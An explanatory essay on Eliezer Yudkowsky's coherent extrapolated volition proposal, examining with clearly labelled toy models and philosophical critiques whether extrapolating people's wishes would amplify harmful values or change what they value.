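# Coherent extrapolated volition and the worry that it would strengthen or change people's values

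## What it means to extrapolate someone's volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the people they wish to be, and then act where those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, set out the idea in the essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it.

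Similar ideas appeared earlier in moral philosophy. The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) gave the name "Ideal Advisor" to a family of views that includes those of Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. On these views, what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to pursue. A page on LessWrong, an online forum, also lists reflective equilibrium as a precursor. This is the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. Yudkowsky's purpose was more practical than these philosophers'. He wanted a question that a machine could answer and act on for all of humanity at once.

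### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. The friend could advise Fred, hand him box B, open both boxes in front of him, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. But Yudkowsky thinks the friend does not help Fred by handing over box A just because he asked for it. Fred asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was there, and he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B.

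The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real Fred that most people would say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they had imagined an alternative Fred. Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the program of a safe AI should contain. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would also have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become cleverer. Different possible future Freds would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

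Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so an AI would need a procedure to work it out, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". The dynamic takes a model of a person's mind, say Fred's, along with whatever else the AI knows, and produces a judgment about Fred's volition. Yudkowsky writes only that the AI does "something complicated" in between. He also warns that calling a program a volition-extrapolating dynamic doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates anyone's volition. Someone could give that name to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

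Yudkowsky told a reader that he envisioned extrapolating from a detailed model of each person's mind. The ideal result is what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into that mind or had the person think for a year, or what opinions the person would hold after fifty more years of growing up. The AI would estimate this result like any other matter of fact.

### The clauses of the definition

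In the 2004 definition, humanity's volition is what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Each condition changes the model of a person in a different way.

Knowing more corrects false beliefs and adds missing ones. The example of Fred and the diamond involves only this kind of change, which is the easiest to accept because Fred would agree with it as soon as he looked inside the boxes.

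Extrapolating what someone would want if they thought faster means giving them more time to think about the same facts. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking better, including what a mind might do with more neurons or more computing power. This is a large extension, because anyone can picture a week's reflection but few people can say what they would conclude with a bigger brain.

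The clause about being more the people we wished we were concerns desires that a person has but would rather not have. In this example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people and somebody must stop him. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it, a hope that would deepen over the years. If the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred gives up the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He distinguishes the "human", meaning what we are, from the "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were, and he wants the extrapolation to capture both. The example depends on Fred's own wish to change, so the clause would not apply to his hatred if he were content with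 it.

"Growing up farther together" means that the AI has to model how people would influence one another through conversation, argument and the spread of ideas. Yudkowsky did not want it to predict what each person would become after making every decision alone, because he hoped that some of this influence makes people kinder. The AI could leave out social influences it judged not worth modelling, such as, in his example, a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

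The rest of the definition covers procedure. The AI should leave options open where people's futures diverge. Before counting one of Fred's desires, it should ask whether he would want that desire counted.

Yudkowsky later restated the idea on a wiki page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which he and other editors last updated in August 2023. It lists three directions for extrapolating one person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. A person who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, might stop after seeing a printout of their own emotions that shows a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them. The list omits growing up together,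 and self-control roughly replaces the 2004 version's wish to be better. Yudkowsky concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolations can go wrong or fail, so Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust one. He called the measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is how unpredictable your volition is. If the best possible prediction is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out.

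Muddle is self-contradiction. Suppose you would not want a banana if you got one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Then neither giving you a banana nor withholding it would satisfy you.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision is at distance zero. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, because he would readily agree once someone explained it. His repudiation of the murder is at medium distance, where a person needs long education and argument before the conclusion looks obvious in hindsight. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines far-future selves who value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone today could follow. He would let them stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not push people into filling their lives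 with cheesecake. He thinks distance and spread should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that".

Yudkowsky set a stricter limit on extrapolation between human beings. A friend should not extrapolate Fred's volition past the point where Fred would readily agree, because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky exempted the AI from this rule because, he argued, a different kind of mind calls for different precautions. A reader who doubts the exemption will find much of CEV alarming, since extrapolating to medium distance yields, by definition, conclusions that the person would not yet accept.

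### From one person to everyone

In the 2004 essay, coherence means strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out on the point in question, with no strong disagreement against it. Unlike a majority vote, it depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create, and he required less agreement to prevent a narrow range of outcomes than to steer the world into one. On Arbital, he gives the example that nearly everyone, after extrapolation, would still want not to be killed by a machine that makes paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with them.

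The extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and counts. Yudkowsky includes every human being now alive, even young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. He and Nate Soares defend this choice again in *Aligned to whom?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it the obvious default that people who disagree about much else could settle on, though they do not claim that it is ideal. Animals, the dead and future generations would have influence only through living people who care about them, or who would care after extrapolation.

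The initial dynamic is the first version of the procedure, which the programmers build. They need not get everything right, because its main purpose is to find out what procedure humanity would want in its place. That might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI at all. This is also why Yudkowsky rejected a first version that gave each person their own wish. He argued that a collective procedure can later decide to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual procedures cannot rewrite the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would last forever. He left open whether a "Last Judge" should review the outcome before it takes effect.

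### Terminal and instrumental values

Whether extrapolation changes a person's values depends on what counts as a value. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* separates things people want for their own sake (terminal values) from things they want only because they expect them to lead to something else (instrumental values). In his example, a person whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin only because it should save her life.

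The essay contains a small model of this choice. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it, and each action has an expected utility, which is the utility of every outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, and then added up:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Let the sister's survival be worth 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. The expected utility of giving the drug is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Suppose the person comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. The person's probabilities change, and the person will fight to keep the drug away from her. But the utilities are still 1 and 0, because the person still wants her to live for its own sake.

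Fred's wish for box A was instrumental in the same way, and correcting it took away nothing he cared about. New facts can alter only instrumental values in this model, because the utilities are fixed from the start. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that human psychology does not run on utility functions, and in the later essay he doubted that anyone can list their own terminal values. A man may say that he wants to ban guns to reduce crime, which itself turns out to be a means to human lives and happiness. His opponent may value freedom for its own sake or for what it brings. Instrumental and terminal values feel alike to the people who hold them, so when an extrapolated person wants something new, it can be hard to tell whether the AI has corrected an instrumental value or replaced a terminal one.

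### A sketch without an algorithm

Yudkowsky stated that the 2004 essay described what he wanted, not how to build it. Two days after the first draft, he decided that he had confused the initial dynamic, a procedure for asking humanity what it wants, with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He then moved his rules about coherence from the initial dynamic to the description of the pleasant world, because he feared that a system built on compromise would offer no way to vote for abandoning compromise. He left the correction in the text and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

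Yudkowsky kept the idea but came to think it should be tried later. On Arbital he calls CEV far too hard for any project's first attempt at advanced AI, because such a system would pursue an open-ended mission on its own authority, its goal refers to itself, and phrases like "know more" already contain value judgments that someone would have to teach the machine. He suggests first building a more limited AI that carries out particular tasks, and says people could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay that MIRI last updated in May 2025, he calls CEV unworkable on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach. He and Soares now regard the topic as mostly a distraction from stopping the development of superintelligence. Since no one can run CEV and inspect the result, every claim about what it would do to a person's values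 is an argument from its definition or from what people are like.

### Two separate worries

One worry is that a person's values would stay the same but be pursued more effectively. The extrapolated person wants what the present person wants, but has true beliefs, better plans and a superintelligence to carry out those plans. This helps Fred get his diamond, but it could be dangerous if he wants something that his ignorance and clumsiness had kept harmless. His neighbours might be alarmed, and so might Fred, if he has wishes he was glad he couldn't pursue well.

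The other worry is that extrapolation would change people's values. The extrapolated Fred spares Steve, which most people will consider an improvement, but the same process might also remove a faith, a loyalty or a way of life that the present Fred would firmly defend. He could reasonably ask why the extrapolated Fred's wishes should count as his own. This matters to other people too, because a neighbour who is decent today might, after extrapolation, want something they would dread.

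## How extrapolation could make existing values more effective

Imagine a shopkeeper who has wanted for years to ruin the rival across the street but has failed. He thinks a rumour about rats will drive away the rival's customers, but nobody believes it. He also likes the passing trade that two shops bring to the street, so he wavers between sabotage and truce. When he does settle on a plan, he usually loses his nerve. His neighbours would shun him if they found out, and he can't afford to undercut the rival's prices for long.

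Each of these obstacles makes the rival safer. Amplification is the effect in which extrapolation leaves a person's goals unchanged but helps them pursue those goals more effectively, here by removing such obstacles.

### Which obstacles extrapolation removes

In the expected-utility model from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, learning more can change the shopkeeper's plans without changing his utilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that he assigns a utility of 1 to his rival's ruin and 0 to the rival's survival, and that he gives the rumour a 70% chance of working when the true figure is 5%. If he knew more, he would drop the rumour. He might also learn that the rival depends on a single supplier, and that luring the supplier away has a 40% chance of closing the rival's shop. His utilities would still be 1 and 0, but his real chance of success would rise from 5% to 40%. With another week to think,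 he might find a plan with a 60% chance.

The clauses in coherent extrapolated volition about knowing more and thinking faster deal with mistaken beliefs and poor plans. In Arbital's description, the extrapolated person knows everything the AI knows and can think as fast as the AI, which goes much further than ordinary advice such as a tip about a supplier.

Inconsistency is harder to deal with. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Whichever pizza they have, they would rather have another. One suggestion is that the AI work out what the person would ask for after learning about circular preferences and seeing their own. That would give it a definite request. The shopkeeper would likewise have to accept that he cannot both ruin his rival and keep the extra trade. He might decide that he cared more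 about the trade, which would keep his rival safe, but if he chose to ruin his rival, he would no longer have any conflicting desire to hold him back.

How extrapolation affects weakness of will depends on which of their own traits people see as weaknesses. A shopkeeper who is ashamed of his spite would become less spiteful, because that is what he wishes. But if he were ashamed of losing his nerve, extrapolation would make him bolder. The "better self-control" in Arbital's definition could also make him bolder. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, gives a more extreme case in a comment under the LessWrong post *managing risks while trying to do good*. He imagines a man called Gregg, whose strongest wish is to become a true believer who never negotiates with heretics or compromises about how the world should look. An AI that extrapolated Gregg towards the person he wishes to be would remove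 whatever now makes him give way.

Much social restraint would stop working under extrapolation, even though nothing in the definition removes it. Neighbours cannot shun a man for a wish that an AI finds in a model of his mind. He needs no accomplices, who might refuse to help, and he breaks no law by having his volition counted. However, the model would still include any shame he has absorbed from other people, because that shame is part of his mind.

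Extrapolation, as defined, also leaves a person's lack of power unchanged. It is a calculation about the person, so the real shopkeeper would remain as ignorant, timid and short of money as before. His wish gains power only if a superintelligence acts on it, and under CEV the AI acts only where many people's volitions agree, so it would not act on a private grudge against one shop. Yudkowsky also guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation a kind of emergency first aid, without deciding humanity's future for it. If CEV went on to shape the world people live in, he thought it should choose a small set of universal background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone.

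This makes general rules more worrying than personal grudges. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people cared about kindness. The other 80% might support a rule that anyone with computing power can do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The 80% would lose nothing under this rule. Nobody can create such beings today, so people who would enjoy tormenting them can't act on that desire.

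### More power, better means and new ends

Giving someone power is different from amplifying what they want. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous but grants it once Fred orders it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between using such a genie to murder someone and shooting them. The genie carries out Fred's decision, including any mistakes in it. If the shopkeeper asked it to spread his rumour to the whole town, everyone would hear it but still not believe it. An AI acting on his volition would know that he wanted the shop closed.

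Power alone can therefore be less dangerous than amplification when a person has a harmful end and a bad plan, but in other cases it can be more dangerous. Habryka's *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) distinguishes a Putin who no longer needs to hold on to power from "more-of-Putin-with-more-power". Autocrats buy off cronies and crush rivals partly because they would lose office if they didn't. A ruler who didn't fear losing office would have less reason to do either, even if he still wanted all the same things for their own sake. Similarly, if the shopkeeper wants his rival gone only so that he can pay his debts, an AI might find him another way to pay them and leave the rival in business.

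Some commenters thought that Habryka was too quick to expect good results from reflection. One pointed out that Putin could become more intelligent and better informed without reflecting on his values, and might lock them in because that would be rational given his current values. Extrapolation would then amplify his values without changing them. Another expected that if Putin had all the power, his extrapolated volition would never be carried out and something "much dumber" would happen. Habryka replied that his argument did not cover such cases, because he had assumed a ruler who had a powerful and largely aligned AI and would avoid stupid mistakes.

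Under CEV, the AI would do the reflecting, so a ruler could not avoid reflection by having no interest in it. But he might still partly control the result, because a person's own wishes help determine which of his desires count. Someone who firmly wants his present loyalties protected from doubt could object to the parts of himself that doubt them. It is unclear from the 2004 essay how far the AI should honour such an objection, since he might change his mind if he knew more.

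Amplification also differs from a change of ends. The shopkeeper who switches from the rumour to the supplier still wants the same thing, and he would agree to the switch as soon as someone explained the plan. If he stopped wanting to ruin anyone, or started wanting to ruin every shop in the town, his ends would have changed. Gregg is a mixed case. He acquires no new doctrine and becomes what he already longs to be, but he loses a willingness to compromise that may now help his neighbours a good deal.

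Cederborg comes close to stating the amplification worry. He argues that a human being who sincerely tries to do good, and succeeds, is very dangerous to other human beings, even without a hunger for power or status. People in many times and places have thought it right for heretics to suffer eternal torture, and he suggests that some participants in the Chinese Cultural Revolution may have considered chaos and innocent deaths acceptable for the sake of moral purity. He considers such people unsafe because the outcome they prefer is unsafe. He concludes that a successful CEV would carry a serious s-risk (a risk of suffering on an enormous scale).

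Cederborg's historical examples are good evidence that sincere people can do great harm with ordinary means, but weaker evidence about what those people would want if they knew more. He acknowledges that a person who wrote about hell in a private diary might find the idea abhorrent after any reasonable extrapolation. His argument requires only that some people would keep the same aims, whether or not many would.

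### How a clearer wish gains weight

A hostile wish could also gain influence without a better plan. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposes giving more weight to agreement when people support a wish "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and less weight to opposition when it is muddled. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He does not say what either group wants.

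Suppose the 10% want to harm someone. They may now also feel pity or guilt, or hold principles that contradict this wish, so it is muddled and counts for little. If extrapolation resolved the contradictions in favour of the wish, the wish would count for more, even though nobody's hatred had grown and nobody had joined the group. This is an inference from Yudkowsky's rules that he does not draw in the essay.

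A toy model, which is not in the essay either, gives a sense of how large the effect could be:

weight = number of people × strength × clarity

Strength measures how much people care, and clarity measures how free their wish is of muddle and spread. Both run from 0 to 1. Ten hostile people care a great deal (0.9) but are confused (0.3). Sixty tolerant people care only mildly (0.2) and are somewhat less confused (0.5). Extrapolation can raise clarity to 0.9 without changing anything else.

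| | Hostile weight | Tolerant weight | Hostile as a share of tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extrapolation | 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 | 45% |
| Both sides become clearer | 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 | 60 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 10.8 | 75% |
| Only the hostile side becomes clearer | 8.1 | 6 | 135% |
| Only the tolerant side becomes clearer | 2.7 | 10.8 | 25% |

When both sides become clearer, the hostile side still loses, but its weight rises from less than half of the tolerant side's to three quarters. The hostile side wins if it alone becomes clearer.

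The hostile side gains in the second row because it started out more confused. Its clarity tripled, while the tolerant side's rose by a factor of 1.8. If the hostile people had started out clearer, the same extrapolation would have favoured the tolerant. So a zealot with a worked-out doctrine has little to gain this way, since his wishes are already clear. The people who could gain most are those whose hatred now conflicts with their better feelings.

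But such people might well resolve the conflict the other way, as Fred does when he gives up his plan to kill Steve. If four of the ten hostile people dropped the wish, the remaining six would have a weight of 6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 4.86, which is 45% of 10.8, the same share the hostile side had before extrapolation. If more than four dropped it, extrapolation would leave the hostile side relatively weaker than it is today.

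Extrapolation could make only one side's values clearer. Yudkowsky notes that extrapolating a person's wish to be better can increase or reduce the spread in their volition. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person, which would reduce the spread. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of other decisions. An open-minded person could easily be in this position, while Gregg knows exactly who he wants to be. In the toy model, the tolerant side needs a clarity above 0.675 to stay ahead of a hostile side at 0.9. However, only clarity on the point in question matters, and people can be unsure about religion, work and where to live yet quite sure that their neighbours should not be persecuted.

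### Blocking protection and causing harm

In Yudkowsky's example, the 10% "counter" the preference of the 60% but do not get their own way instead. How much they gain from the rule that coherence is easier to block than to create depends on whether they are proposing something or opposing it.

Suppose that opposition counts one and a half times as much as support, and that the tolerant side wants the AI to protect a despised group. Before extrapolation, the hostile side's opposition has a weight of 2.7 × 1.5 = 4.05 against the tolerant side's 6, so the AI protects the group. After extrapolation makes both sides clearer, the opposition has 8.1 × 1.5 = 12.15 against 10.8, and the protection fails. If the hostile side instead asks the AI to attack the group, the tolerant side becomes the opposition, with a weight of 10.8 × 1.5 = 16.2 against 8.1, and the attack fails. Under such a rule, a strong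 and clear-headed minority would find it much easier to block the AI from protecting a group than to have the AI harm it, but the lack of protection might still be dangerous for a group that other people already want to harm.

Distance would reduce some of these gains. If the AI can remove the muddle only by simulating years of education and argument, the resulting wish is further from the present person and counts for less. The power to block would shrink least, because distance weakens objections more slowly than requests.

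Yudkowsky gives an example of people who would want muddled opposition to count for less. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to build a safe AI, and who fear their own mistakes as much as he fears his. They would advise him to include everyone in the world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. But only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, even against muddled opposition at short distance, because they expect everyone to accept Islam by then. They may be wrong about that, but any group that expects further thought to prove it right has a reason to want muddled objections given less weight.

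CEV might not use these weights at all. When Yudkowsky moved the coherence rules out of the initial dynamic, he thought a "sufficiently strong win" might have to be enough to rewrite the dynamic completely, without a compromise. In that case, raising the hostile share from 45% to 75% might gain nothing, while raising it to 135% could matter a great deal if the margin were large enough.

Arbital keeps the idea that a few strong preferences can balance many weak ones. It refers to a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which each view has a limited amount of influence, much of which can go toward one decision. Strong feelings about one issue would then reduce a person's influence on other issues, which doesn't happen in the toy model.

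Cederborg shows how, under a different rule from CEV's, a few people with extreme values could decide the outcome for everyone. An AI gives each person a utility function running from the worst outcome it can think of for that person to the best, and picks the outcome with the highest total. After extrapolation, Gregg gives the world described in his sacred texts the highest possible score and every other world the lowest. The present Gregg still compromises now and then, so his scores would be less extreme. Suppose, for illustration, that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and that one person in a thousand is like the extrapolated Gregg. The other 999 dislike his world, but a superintelligence can imagine fates so much worse that each of them scores it only 0.0005 below the world they would choose. Together they lose 999 × 0.0005, or about 0.5, while Gregg gains 1, so the AI picks Gregg's world.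 The example depends on measuring everyone's wishes against the worst imaginable outcome, which CEV does not require.

### Kind wishes grow stronger too

An obvious reply is that extrapolation would also help the shopkeeper's neighbours, who would like both shops to survive. They too would have better information, more resolve and a superintelligence acting on what they agree about. Arbital gives a hopeful example of the weighting rule. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI.

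Yudkowsky adds a reason to expect kind wishes to gain more than hostile ones. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, and so may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but these hatreds point in opposite directions and cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up, like the photons in a laser. The toy model gives the same result if the ten hostile people hate five different groups, with two people hating each. After extrapolation, each pair has a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 against 10.8, or 15%, compared with 75% if all ten hated the same group.

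This reply works well when hatred is mutual and evenly matched. It works less well for a small group that many people despise, because its members' wishes are too few to cancel those of the people who despise them. It works even less well for victims whose own volitions are not extrapolated. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of people would enjoy ruling over artificial people so much that their wishes outweigh a strong objection from the other 10%. The artificial people's volitions are not counted, so only the 10% can speak for them. Although kind wishes also grow stronger, the result still depends on how many people hold each wish, how much they care, and whether the wishes concern the same people or things.

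### Growing up together

The shopkeeper's neighbours might also restrain him within the extrapolation, if the AI models people growing up together, as Yudkowsky wanted. The modelled shopkeeper would talk to his neighbours and perhaps to his rival, hear what they thought of him, and have years to become ashamed or make friends.

Conversation during extrapolation could restore some of the restraint a person loses when nobody can shun or punish him, but only by changing his mind. In ordinary life, a threat can restrain a man who never changes his mind. A commenter on Habryka's post observes that Stalin and the Kim dynasty became more brutal once the checks on their power disappeared. If what other people could do to them was mainly what had held these men back, conversation would not fully replace those checks. An extrapolated shopkeeper who still wants to ruin his rival after fifty years of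 listening to others would not have been restrained by the conversation.

People can also make each other worse. The Cultural Revolution, Cederborg's example of zeal for moral purity, was a mass movement whose members spent a great deal of time influencing one another. The AI could leave out some of these influences, but Yudkowsky made their inclusion depend on what people want, and members of a movement usually want to stay among fellow members. Arbital's shorter definition doesn't mention growing up together, so anyone who relies on this reply has to use the 2004 version or assume that a person who considered all the arguments would be influenced by their neighbours' arguments.

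## How extrapolation could change what a person values

Suppose the extrapolated shopkeeper no longer wants to ruin anyone. Amplification cannot explain this, because he has lost the goal that would be amplified. The expected-utility model rules out such a change, but people do not work like the model. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), imagines a robot called Clippy whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its utility function. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that its goal had not changed. A human mind has no such slot. Its beliefs, desires, habits and feelings are entangled, and extrapolation is meant to work out from them what the person values. So nobody can tell the AI to hold the values fixed while improving everything else.

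### Four ways an end can change

An end can rest on a false belief. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. Carlsmith treats this as an ordinary mistake about means, since Alfred wanted to make a conscious puppy happy and was failing. That description fits less well for a monk who has spent forty years serving God. If the AI concluded that there is no God, it would give that belief to its model of the monk, and the modeled monk would have no God to serve. He might still want to live humbly and feed the poor, but he never thought of God as a means to those things. An AI that reached the opposite conclusion could upset a contented atheist's life just as much.

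A person may also give up an end because it conflicts with another. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. These opinions are inconsistent, so he has to give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which. Carlsmith's Giovanni would decide that the cases differ after all and could go on buying suits, while a slightly different Giovanni would start giving away the money he spends on clothes.

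Sometimes the person wants their values to change. Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't. Extrapolation would fulfill that wish, as it does for Fred. Most people would welcome this, but Carlsmith asks why a desire about a desire should automatically win. Harriet's spite might be stronger than her wish to be rid of it. Yudkowsky's procedure gives priority to the wish, since she would not want her spite counted. For the same reason, it would remove the pity of a prison guard who thinks pity is weakness.

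Finally, an argument or an experience could persuade a person to value different things. In one example, Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that a malaria charity could probably use the money to save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would donate the money instead, even without learning any new facts. But Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too is inclined to call it brainwashing, although after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. To extrapolate her values, someone has to decide whether her extrapolated self reads the novel.

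### How the order of learning could matter

A person's values often depend on the order of their experiences. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is keen on cryptocurrency, and you go on to read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If you had met someone else first, you might have found Seneca dull. Carlsmith suspects that this path dependence could persist even in someone who eventually reads, learns and experiences everything.

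A toy model with invented numbers shows how extrapolation could change what a person values. Let x measure how much a woman cares about strangers, from 0 to 1. Reading the egoist novel halves x, but only if x is below 0.6, because a committed altruist isn't swayed by it. Volunteering in a hospital for a month moves x halfway to 1, but only if x is at least 0.4, because someone who cares less learns nothing there. She starts at 0.5 and does both in every round.

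| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Hospital first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 1 |

She reads the same book and works on the same wards in both cases, but she becomes a complete egoist in one and a complete altruist in the other. More of the same experiences would not bring the two versions together. But the order of the experiences matters only if she starts between 0.4 and 0.6. If she starts at 0.3, she ends at 0 in either order, and if she starts at 0.7, she ends at 1. Path dependence might therefore affect mainly people who are undecided, and only experiments could show how many people are undecided in this way about anything important.

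Yudkowsky's measure of spread deals with part of the problem. If the AI tried both orders, it would find two very different endpoints, treat her volition on this question as spread out, and leave her options open. But an AI that always presented the novel first would report a confident answer.

### Different starting procedures

The spread of results within one procedure also doesn't show what a different procedure would have found. Suppose one team's AI lets a person's present ideals overrule new experiences, while another team's AI lets new experiences overrule those ideals. If each AI then asks its extrapolated version of the person which procedure to use from now on, both versions may choose the procedure that produced them.

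Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen. He writes that different satisfactory definitions of volition may fall into different "self-consistent attractors", though they may all converge. An attractor is an endpoint that draws in whatever starts near it, as 0 and 1 do in the toy model. He suggests that CEV could survey the possible endpoints to see whether one is obviously best. If several remain, each the best by its own standard, he writes "okay. Whatever", so long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". He adds that life is chaotic, so a webcomic or a bird chirping in the programmers' window might also have a huge effect on humanity's future.

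He has a point, since accidents shaped everyone's present values too, and people who owe theirs to a chance meeting rarely think of them as fake. But somebody has to judge whether an endpoint is a nice place to live. If the people who end up there judge, nearly every endpoint will pass. Carlsmith considers this kind of self-approval too easy to get, because anyone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you think of the brainwashing as enlightenment.

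Yudkowsky guards against this by starting from the present person and moving in steps. He thinks it is circular to ask what you would call wisdom if you were wiser, but you can ask what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. You can then put the same question to that wiser self, and keep track of the growing distance from your present self. Brainwashing would be ruled out at the first step, because hardly anyone's present idea of wisdom includes it. The steps could still lead to different results, and it is hard to say when they should end. Carlsmith asks why ten copies of you should think for a thousand years, rather than a hundred copies, or for a billion years.

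### Whether an ideal adviser could speak for the person

Philosophers raised similar doubts in the 1990s about the ideal-adviser views that preceded CEV. Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of these views by the intuitions that a person's good should be linked in some way to what moves her, and that what would move her if she were fully informed is an improvement on what moves her now. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, explain why these views are based on what the informed self would advise rather than what she would want for herself. For example, it might be good for someone to look up when a film starts. Her fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up, but would still advise her to.

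Rosati argues that such an adviser might not speak for the person at all. Her reasoning, as Norlin (1995) describes it in a review of her article, is that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. To understand every option fully, an adviser needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. For example, if a woman freely tells her friends their faults, her adviser must empathise with the friends to know how this feels to them. But an adviser with empathy may want things that the woman doesn't care about, and then its wishes have no more claim on her than an imaginary chocolate lover's wishes have on someone who hates chocolate.

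Norlin replies that the adviser could know only what the person herself is capable of knowing, a version he thinks Rosati might accept. This would keep the adviser recognisable but make CEV far more modest, since Arbital describes the extrapolated person as knowing everything the AI knows. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, instead answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what already motivates her. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, a kinder adviser does speak for her. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were has much the same effect, but neither approach helps if she likes being blunt.

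Rosati also doubts that one adviser could compare very different lives. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness", in Norlin's phrase, also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes the same. Fully appreciating each life takes a different sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character from one to the other, and so would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is puzzling, but not that one is impossible.

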